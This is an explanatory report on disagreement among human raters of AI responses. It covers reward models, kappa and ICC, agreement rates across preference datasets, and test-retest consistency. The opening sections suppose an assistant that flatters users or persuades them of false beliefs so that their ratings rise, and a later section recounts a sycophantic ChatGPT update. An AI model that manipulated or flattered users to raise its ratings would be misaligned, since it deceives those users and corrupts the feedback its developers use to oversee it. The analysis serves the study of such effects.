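# Rater disagreement in preference data and how small a rating shift can be detected

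## What a rating records and how disagreement is measured

Preference data are records of human judgments about the output of AI systems. A company that builds an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude first trains a language model to continue text, then adjusts the model so that people find its answers better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The ratings are noisy because people disagree about the same response, and one person may judge it differently on a second look.

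An assistant might change a user's mood or beliefs in a way that affects the user's later ratings. For example, suppose an assistant praises a user's business plan, and the user, now in a good mood, gives a thumbs-up to an unrelated answer an hour later. Or suppose the assistant talks a user into a false belief, and the user then rates a response more highly because it fits that belief. A rating shift is the average change in ratings caused in this way. If such shifts exist, training on the ratings could reward an assistant for causing them. Whether an analyst could find them in the data depends on how large they are compared with ordinary disagreement among raters.

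### How people rate responses

In the most common format, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A preference label records that choice. Many interfaces also let the rater record how much better it is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, whose even number of steps rules out a tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to A or B before training, which discards most of this detail. The choice is also relative, so when both responses are wrong, the rater still picks the less bad one.

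An absolute rating is a score or a thumbs-up that a person gives to one response or conversation on its own. Scores from 1 to 5 are common. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) starts from the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models on a slider from 1 to 100. The slider hid the number so that raters would not anchor on it.

Thumbs and emoji take even less effort to collect, since users leave them without being asked, but they are sparse. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart ("Love") reaction in Meta's AI chatbot and found that roughly 0.1% of the model's messages received one. Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation warmly, so it may reflect how the whole conversation felt as much as the quality of the last message.

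It also matters who does the rating. When a paid annotator rates a stranger's transcript, the assistant's effect on the stranger's mood is unlikely to influence the label. In PRISM, and in any product with a thumbs-up button, users rate their own conversations. Lambert lists whether the user and the rater should be different people as an open question. Separating them would be meant to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct them or qualify its answer.

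### From ratings to a training signal

A reward model is a model that developers train on human ratings to predict them. For preference labels the standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a single score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

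Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater chooses A, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log P(the choice the rater made). When A leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A surprising label therefore shifts the scores more than an expected one, and the shifts cancel out when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on generative models, describes the aim of the training in the same terms.

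If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. If a rating shift brings the number to 72, the difference becomes 0.94, regardless of why the two extra raters chose A.

The fitted score is a summary that depends on which raters the developer sampled and how the loss function combines their judgments, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, so it does not represent a neutral human opinion. The formula also assumes that each response has one fixed score, but Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that preferences drift during and after labeling.

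Absolute ratings need a different kind of model. Han and colleagues labeled a million chatbot messages 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if not, raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict the probability of a heart. Some systems use both kinds of model. For the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model of annotators' choices as the main reward. Classifiers trained on user signals, such as a thumbs-up or a continued conversation, have a supporting role because the user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

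In the last step of training, whatever the kind of reward, the assistant writes responses, the reward signals score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training this way. The post discusses an update that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

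A general lift in mood affects a thumbs-up rating but not a pairwise comparison. If a cheerful user likes everything a little more, so that r_A and r_B rise by the same amount, their difference and the predicted choice stay the same. But if the user adopts a new belief that only response A agrees with, the difference changes, and so does the preference label.

### The parts of a single rating

It is useful to write a rating as a sum:

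rating = item quality + stable taste + occasion noise + rating shift

Item quality here means the average verdict of the whole population of raters under ordinary conditions, which is not necessarily the correct verdict. Stable taste is one rater's lasting difference from that average. Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's judgments of the same item between occasions, due to factors such as tiredness, hurry or the weather.

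The division follows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, written for cancer doctors, summarizes their terms: level noise arises because some judges are consistently harsher than others, and pattern noise because judges react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is the temporary part of pattern noise. Stable taste, as defined here, covers level noise and the rest of pattern noise. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* applied the same scheme to the human labels on two tests for AI systems and found a non-trivial amount of noise in both.

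In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery. Response A is short and cautious, and response B is long and encouraging. Five raters score both on a 100-point scale, and the table gives each rater's gap, which is the score for A minus the score for B. A positive gap produces the label A. Before a second round of ratings, the assistant persuades all five raters that most small businesses succeed, which moves every gap 3 points toward B.

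| Rater | Quality gap | Stable taste | Occasion noise | Gap and label | Rating shift | New gap and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +10 | 0 | +16, A | −3 | +13, A |
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +2 | +12, A | −3 | +9, A |
| 3 | +6 | −2 | −6 | −2, B | −3 | −5, B |
| 4 | +6 | −4 | +3 | +5, A | −3 | +2, A |
| 5 | +6 | −8 | +1 | −1, B | −3 | −4, B |

Rater 5 prefers B as a matter of taste. Rater 3 would normally prefer A by 4 points but chose B because of a momentary lapse. The persuasion reduced the average gap from 6 points to 3, but none of the five labels changed. Among thousands of raters, some would be within 3 points of the line between preferring A and preferring B, and their labels would flip.

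(The table keeps the occasion noise the same in both rounds so that the shift stands out. Real raters would draw fresh noise each time. They might also call such small gaps a tie: when Broukhim and colleagues' raters picked a winner between two written responses, their scores for the two typically lay 34 points apart.)

The parts combine by adding their squares. In the table, the variance due to taste is 40 and the variance due to occasion noise is 10, so the total noise variance is 50. The shift contributes 3² = 9. Kahneman and his co-authors give the general form, in which total squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, and a rating shift acts as a bias.

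Occasion noise and a shift can both come from mood, but only occasion noise averages out. Moods unrelated to the assistant raise some ratings and lower others, so their effects cancel over many independent raters. A mood that the assistant causes in most of its users pushes ratings in one direction, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it from the average. Nobody can tell from a single rating how much of it comes from taste, occasion noise or a shift. Separating taste from occasion noise requires repeat ratings by the same people, and isolating a shift requires comparing users the assistant influenced with users it didn't, ideally assigned to the two groups at random.

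### Raw agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of noise is raw agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often two different raters give the same label to the same pair of responses. Test-retest agreement is how often one rater gives the same label to the same pair on two occasions. In the table, three raters chose A and two chose B. Five raters can be paired in ten ways. Three of those pairings agree on A and one agrees on B, so inter-rater agreement is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

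Raw agreement has a well-known weakness, which is that people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept to their usual mix of answers but ignored the item. If two raters agree on 70% of items and each chooses response A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, and kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If they instead rate single responses, still agree on 70%, and each give a thumbs-up to 80%, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. Kappa is lower in the second case because chance alone would produce nearly all of the agreement.

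*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two veterinary eye specialists judged from the left eye whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa was 0.77. A low kappa can therefore result from careless raters or merely from one answer being much more common than the other, and it is hard to interpret without the proportion of each answer.

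This problem largely doesn't affect preference labels. If the analyst decides by coin flip which response to call A, each letter wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Both raters' labels must refer to the response itself, not its position on the screen. Broukhim and colleagues computed one chance-corrected measure from labels that recorded only whether the preferred response came first or second, and got a value near zero. They attributed this to the alternating order, because two raters who preferred the same response but saw it in different positions were counted as disagreeing.

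The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items rated. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, the item's true deviation from that mean, and error. It estimates the variances of the true deviations and the error from the spread of scores between items and within each item. Suppose two raters give one response 8 and 6, a second 6 and 4, and a third 2 and 4. The responses' average scores are then 7, 5 and 3.

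- The mean square between items is 2 × (2² + 0² + 2²) / 2 = 8.
- The mean square within items is (2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.
- With two raters, ICC = (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6.

So 60% of the variance reflects the responses, and 40% reflects raters and occasions. ICC comes in several versions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares human and AI judges of chatbot responses, reports one that excludes a judge's general harshness and one that counts it as disagreement. ICC also depends on whether it describes one rating or an average of several. Broukhim and colleagues' text ratings had an ICC of 0.24 for a single rater and 0.74 for the average of about nine raters.

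### From agreement to label variance

An analyst needs the variance of a label to calculate how many labels it takes to detect a shift. Published studies mostly report raw agreement instead, but a short identity relates it to the variance.

Let p be the share of raters in the population who prefer A on some item, and draw two raters at random. Both choose A with probability p², and both choose B with probability (1−p)². They therefore agree with probability

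p² + (1−p)² = 1 − 2p(1−p)

Code a label as 1 for A and 0 for B. Its variance on that item is p(1−p), so the agreement rate equals one minus twice the variance. Writing a for the agreement rate and solving for the variance gives

label variance = (1 − a) / 2

Because the relation is linear, it also holds for averages over many items, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. With agreement of 63%, the average variance within items is 0.37/2 = 0.185. With 81%, it is 0.19/2 = 0.095, about half as much. The maximum is 0.25, reached when raters split evenly on every item. Agreement of 63%, and therefore an average variance of 0.185, could arise because raters split about 75 to 25 on every item, or because they are unanimous on 26% of items and evenly divided on the rest.

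The formula assumes that raters judge independently, ties are not allowed, and the population is large. For the five bakery raters, where p = 0.6, the formula gives 52% agreement but counting pairs gives 40%, because the formula includes pairs in which a rater is matched with themselves. Counting pairs is therefore the right way to estimate agreement from a small panel.

Agreement is also a poor measure of how lopsided opinion is. The preference margin δ is the distance of p from 50%, and the agreement rate is ½ + 2δ². Because δ is squared, agreement stays near 50% until the margin is large. When 60% of raters prefer A, two raters picked at random agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% if opinion were evenly split.

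## How often different raters disagree about the same responses

When two people compare the same pair of AI responses, they usually choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Published kappas vary far more, from 0.27 to 0.89, but much of that range reflects how developers handled ties and which ratings they discarded.

### Figures from the first preference datasets

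*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) had people pick the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Hired labelers made the same choice as the authors about 40% of the time.

OpenAI's next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), switched to comparing pairs of responses. Labelers read two summaries of a Reddit post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. To measure agreement, the researchers counted only which summary each person preferred and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time on the training data and 73% in the main evaluations. On one subset, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) and with the labelers 77% (±2 points), so the two rates may not differ.

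OpenAI kept only those of these labelers who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and it dismissed the weakest as the project went on. Unscreened labelers would probably have agreed with each other less often.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group who didn't produce any. Only the first group had to pass a screening test on spotting harmful content and on sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, so this kind of screening doesn't seem to raise agreement.

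The best-known low agreement figure is the 63% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports it as agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who made the labels, though later papers often quote it as agreement between annotators. Anthropic let the crowdworkers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for agreement. The crowdworkers were also rating replies to their own messages, so they may have known better than a researcher what they wanted.

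Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 HH-RLHF pairs. Two students judged each pair, choosing A, B or no preference, with deliberately vague instructions about "quality". They gave the same answer 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer.

The 22-point gap between these figures is the share of pairs on which exactly one student had no preference. Since 20% of all labels were "no preference", both students must have had no preference on about 9% of pairs. That leaves 50% on which both chose the same response and 19% on which they chose opposite ones. So when both students took a side, they agreed about 72% of the time (50 out of 69). This is almost the same as OpenAI's figure for summaries, which also excludes indifferent raters. Agreement was easier on HH-RLHF,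 though, because Anthropic had already dropped comparisons on which the crowdworker's preference was as weak as the scale allowed.

### Newer datasets with several raters per pair

Most early datasets have one label for most pairs, so researchers could measure agreement only on a small shared sample. Newer ones collect several labels throughout. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report a kappa of 0.268 for it. They use a weighted version, which takes the size of a disagreement into account:

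weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap if an analyst paired scores at random)

They also found that preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs, meaning that raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. On 11% of pairs, some raters significantly preferred response A and others significantly preferred response B.

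The chance of at least one dissenter grows with the number of raters, so the 39% does not mean that two raters agree 61% of the time. Suppose that for each pair of responses, 90% of people prefer response A. Two raters would then agree on 82% of pairs, three would all agree on 73%, and four on 66%. With four raters, about a third of the pairs would look disputed even though a large majority prefers A in every one.

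For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five people gave each response an absolute rating on a five-step scale. The published dataset leaves out many of the scores, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the full set and treated the difference between each rater's scores for the two responses in a pair as a preference. They found a kappa of 0.389 and diverging preferences on 24% of pairs. Some of the gap from MultiPref's 39% may arise because most HelpSteer2 responses had three raters instead of four.

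Meta's Community Alignment dataset has the most raters per prompt. It contains about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Each person chose the best of four responses, and for 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set. The dataset records each person's choice separately, so an analyst can estimate how opinion splits on a single prompt. But chance agreement among four options is far below 50%, so an agreement rate calculated from these data wouldn't be comparable with the others here.

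The responses are also unusual because the researchers prompted a model to write answers that reflect different values. A grieving user might see one reply that appeals to religious faith and another that is secular. The researchers did this because ordinary sampling gave people little to disagree about. When they tested 21 language models, in 60% to 80% of cases a set of four ordinary responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. If both responses are secular, a religious and a secular rater may well pick the same one for its clearer layout. Agreement on ordinary pairs can therefore understate how much people differ.

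### Why the rates differ

The difficulty of the comparison matters a good deal. Among OpenAI's researchers, agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same model and about 80% when one came from a model and the other was the human-written reference. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, had four raters per pair. It reports average agreement of 67.0%, with a range from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. (It compares each rater with the other three, so the figure isn't quite the agreement between two raters.)

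In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students judged 300 pairs of Chinese responses, and their agreement was higher, between 76.7% and 80.0%. Each pair came from two different models, drawn from a pool ranging from very small to very large, so many of the differences in quality were probably obvious. The students also had similar backgrounds. Six AI models judged the same pairs and agreed with each other about 90% to 96% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found more agreement among AI models than among people, and they suggest that the higher agreement among models may reflect a shared bias.

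Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. A single question makes each rater weigh helpfulness against safety, and people do this differently. In *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. They saw a list of key features to consider for each prompt, which left them less room to apply their own standards.

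In the one direct test, raters agreed about as often when they scored responses singly as when they compared them in pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did both, using a scale from 1 to 5 for the single scores. They agreed on 59% of direct comparisons and on 54% of the preferences implied by their scores, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38. Forcing a choice does bring out finer distinctions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare the HelpSteer2 responses directly, without the option of a tie. The raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

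Kappa also depends on how spread out the scores are. In HelpSteer2, the initial kappa was 0.465 for helpfulness but only 0.169 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.6 out of 4, so raters had few real differences to agree on. The same problem arose with the two eye specialists, who passed nearly every dog.

### How filtering raises agreement

The helpfulness kappa in HelpSteer2 later rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe several changes behind this:

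- Nvidia and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines for awkward cases.
- When the first three raters disagreed by more than two points, two more rated the response, and only the three most concordant ratings counted.
- Reviewers checked every annotation at least twice, and the contractor removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others.

Nvidia then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining scores still differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, Nvidia removed about half of all annotations.

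Clearer guidelines may have led to real improvement, but keeping only the three ratings that agree most raises agreement even when raters are guessing. If five raters each flip a coin to choose A or B, at least three will match, so the three ratings kept will always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a scale with more steps, but it still raises agreement. It also applies where disagreement was greatest, because only the disputed responses received extra raters.

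In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering alone raised the agreement between raters, without anyone changing an answer. Raters compared pairs of responses directly on a scale from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), and the raw kappa was 0.489. Nvidia then kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these lay more than two steps apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. For example, if four people gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, Nvidia would drop the −3 and then the whole pair, because the other three ratings span four steps. Excluding the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised kappa further, to 0.878. Dsouza and Kovatchev similarly raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72 by dropping the most disputed 13% of their pairs.

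*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 40,000 pairs, reports the highest kappa, 0.890, and credits strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. The researchers kept the three closest of three to five ratings and excluded pairs on which these differed by more than two steps. The same filter had already raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 in the earlier dataset, so it could produce most of the new figure without any improvement in the raters.

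Comparing the subsets partly tests whether recruitment affected agreement. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience for the programming questions, but kappa was about the same for these (0.894 and 0.897) as for general questions, which had no such requirement (0.896). The specialist questions may have been harder, which would hide some of the benefit of recruiting qualified raters. Kappa was lower in the multilingual subset (0.857), but its raters gave fewer extreme scores. The published spreads imply that the average squared gap between two retained ratings was about 0.9 in both the general and multilingual subsets, so raters probably disagreed by about the same amount in each.

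Filtering may make sense for training a good reward model, although OpenAI found in its summarization work that attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. But the filtered kappa is misleading about how noisy a new rating will be, and the raw value of 0.489 is a much better guide to how well two new raters would agree. Weighted kappa behaves much like an ICC, so one minus kappa is roughly the share of variance that comes from disagreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, this share is about 51% before filtering and 12% after.

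### How many raters make a reliable average

Broukhim and colleagues directly tested how reliability grows with the number of raters. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Of the 106 people they recruited, 94 passed an attention check. Each person rated the responses to about 20 prompts, and each response received about nine ratings in each format. The researchers excluded offensive or distressing content, so the study provides little evidence about disputes over safety.

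The single-rater ICC was 0.24 for text (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) and 0.31 for audio (0.23 to 0.38), a difference that was not statistically significant. For text, this means only about a quarter of the variance in a single rating came from differences between the responses. The rest was noise, which in this version of the ICC includes a rater's general harshness.

An average is more reliable because individual differences partly cancel. If a single rating has an ICC of ρ, the average of k independent ratings has

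ICC of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Raters per response | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and 0.75 to 0.9 is good. Moderate reliability therefore takes four raters for text and three for audio. Good reliability takes about ten for text and seven for audio. Most preference datasets have one to four raters per item.

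These figures measure how well an average separates good responses from bad ones across all 100 prompts. Choosing the better of two similar answers to the same prompt is harder. The researchers also had an AI model score the responses, then sorted the prompts by the gap between its two scores. A single person's rating picked the same winner as the full panel 76% to 78% of the time where the gap was widest, but only 49% to 52% of the time where it was narrowest, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest using two raters when the AI model's scores clearly differ and three otherwise.

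The format changed which response won. Readers and listeners, each averaged over about nine people, favored the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Individual prompts moved in both directions, with no overall shift toward one response. Many pairs were close, so some of these reversals would occur by chance between two panels of nine even in the same format. Context also seems to matter. The winner flipped on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous message, compared with 35% of the others.

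The study also found smaller influences on ratings. Participants scored the second response they saw about 2.6 points higher than the first on the 100-point scale. Varying the order keeps this effect from favoring either response overall, but the effect still adds to disagreement between individuals. Longer responses also scored higher, especially in text. Scores from people who had held the original PRISM conversations and from outsiders who read them differed by only 0.4 points on average, though the difference could be larger in particular kinds of conversation.

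### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why raters disagree. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then applied it to 50 new pairs from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
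|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request: the responses interpret it differently | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
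| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Some raters presumably wanted the full list of considerations, while others wanted a quick answer. The large differences in the refusal rows are probably due more to the prompts in each dataset than to the raters.

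The percentages are rough, since each comes from a sample of 50 to 100 pairs and could easily be off by ten points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text of the responses, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59). Many pairs differ noticeably in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

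### Error or difference in taste

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements they studied involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request, on which reasonable people can differ. If they are right, training a model on the majority's choice discards information about what the minority wants.

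Other evidence suggests a larger role for error. When OpenAI's researchers discussed the summaries, their agreement rose from 65–80% to about 95%. Discussion can reveal a detail that one person missed, but it is unlikely to change a settled preference for short answers. It may also just lead people to give way to a colleague. Taking the majority of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%, as we would expect if some individual labels were mistakes. But summaries have a clearer standard than open-ended chat, where taste probably matters more.

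Dsouza and Kovatchev's results fit neither account neatly. Their students mostly disagreed about different pairs when comparing responses directly than when scoring each response separately, and the correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was only 0.2. Stable differences in taste should have produced more overlap. However, two students per pair give such a crude measure of disagreement that the correlation would probably be low anyway.

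The distinction between error and taste matters to a developer because clearer instructions can reduce errors but won't change people's tastes. It matters much less to an analyst looking for an average shift. Suppose the analyst randomly assigns users to two groups, one of which talks to an assistant that puts people in a good mood, and compares the average ratings. By chance, one group may contain more people who like long answers, or more who misread the question. Either imbalance changes the difference between the averages, so the uncertainty depends on the total variance. In the bakery example, only the total noise variance of 50 would matter if the two groups contained different people. Differences in taste cancel only if the same people rate under both conditions.

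The table gives the variance of a label, calculated as half the disagreement rate. It leaves out datasets that report only kappa, such as MultiPref and the HelpSteer series. When agreement is measured between two different groups, systematic differences between the groups also lower it, so the formula gives an upper limit on the average variance within the groups. The formula also gives an upper limit when a tie counts as a separate answer, provided the analyst codes a tie as half a vote for each response. Except for harmlessness judgments, most values are between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.25.

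| Dataset | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Label variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, training data | Labelers, ties excluded | 72% | 0.140 |
| OpenAI summaries, subset | Researchers, ties excluded | 73% | 0.135 |
| OpenAI summaries, subset | Labelers and researchers, ties excluded | 77% | at most 0.115 |
| InstructGPT | Contractors who made the training data | 72.6% | 0.137 |
| InstructGPT | Separate group of contractors | 77.3% | 0.114 |
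| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | at most 0.185 |
| HH-RLHF, relabeled by Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, ties excluded | about 72% | 0.14 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% | 0.192 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 0.155 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Crowdworkers | 66.5% | 0.167 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students | 70% | 0.150 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students | 86% | 0.070 |
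| Jin and colleagues | PhD students, ties counted as an answer | 76.7% to 80.0% | at most 0.100 to 0.117 |

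## How much one rater's judgments change on repetition

People who compare the same two AI responses a second time often change their minds. In a small test with a three-day gap, they chose the same response 68% of the time, about as often as two different people agree. Raters in another study were more consistent, but they judged similarity instead of preference and repeated each judgment in the same round of questions. Long before AI assistants were trained on human feedback, research on film ratings found that people contradict themselves.

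### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people like it when an assistant uses what it remembers about them. Each of the 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one response in each pair drawing on their personal details and the other not. The researchers kept 15 of 100 pairs per person, choosing those in which the use of memory made the most substantial difference, so few pairs should have been nearly identical. Participants answered on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "about the same".

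Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and treat all 75 comparisons as independent, but each person contributed seven or eight, and some people are probably more consistent than others. If the results from one person had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 75 comparisons would give about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to 54% to 80%. The 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, although we would expect a gap in that direction because a small lapse is enough to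 reverse a slight preference.

The treatment of ties makes the 68% harder to interpret. All 75 first answers favored one response, whereas 18% of answers in the whole study were "about the same", so the researchers apparently retested only comparisons in which the person had expressed a preference. People could again answer "about the same" the second time, which the study's definition would count as a change. Some of the 24 changes may therefore be switches to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

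If 18% of the second answers were ties, only 10 or 11 people would have reversed their answers, and those who took a side both times would have agreed with themselves about 83% of the time. If the study had forced a choice and people had guessed in place of those ties, self-agreement would have been about 77%. So 68% is probably too low an estimate of self-agreement for datasets that don't allow ties.

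The mix of retested comparisons, however, raised overall agreement, because strong preferences made up 61% of them but only about 43% of the preferences in the full dataset. With the full dataset's mix, overall agreement would fall to about 65%.

If a person makes their usual choice with probability q, their test-retest agreement is q² + (1−q)², the same formula as for two raters. If all the comparisons in each group were alike, the 58.6% agreement for slight preferences would mean that people pick their usual favorite about 71% of the time, and the 73.9% agreement for strong preferences would mean that they do so about 85% of the time.

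### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who contradicted themselves. PRISM's scores run from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

The researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then paired prompts that the same person had rated and whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.90 for PRISM or 0.70 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

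Neither percentage is a test-retest rate. PRISM matched the prompts but not the responses being scored. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses, and the same model wrote both responses in 44 of those. In the other 71 pairs, the person may have scored the responses differently because one was better.

Among the 44 exact repeats, one person said "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give when they have no real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, and one person scored it 87 and then 54.

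These 44 cases show that large changes happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. This selection also raises the average gap, which is 35 points.

The paper also gives an average gap of 23.7 points across all the candidate pairs in PRISM, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% inconsistency rate. If 80% of the pairs had gaps below 15 points, they would contribute less than 12 points to the average, so the other 20% would need an average gap of more than 58 points. If the consistent pairs averaged a more plausible 5 points, the inconsistent ones would need to average about 99, the full length of the scale.

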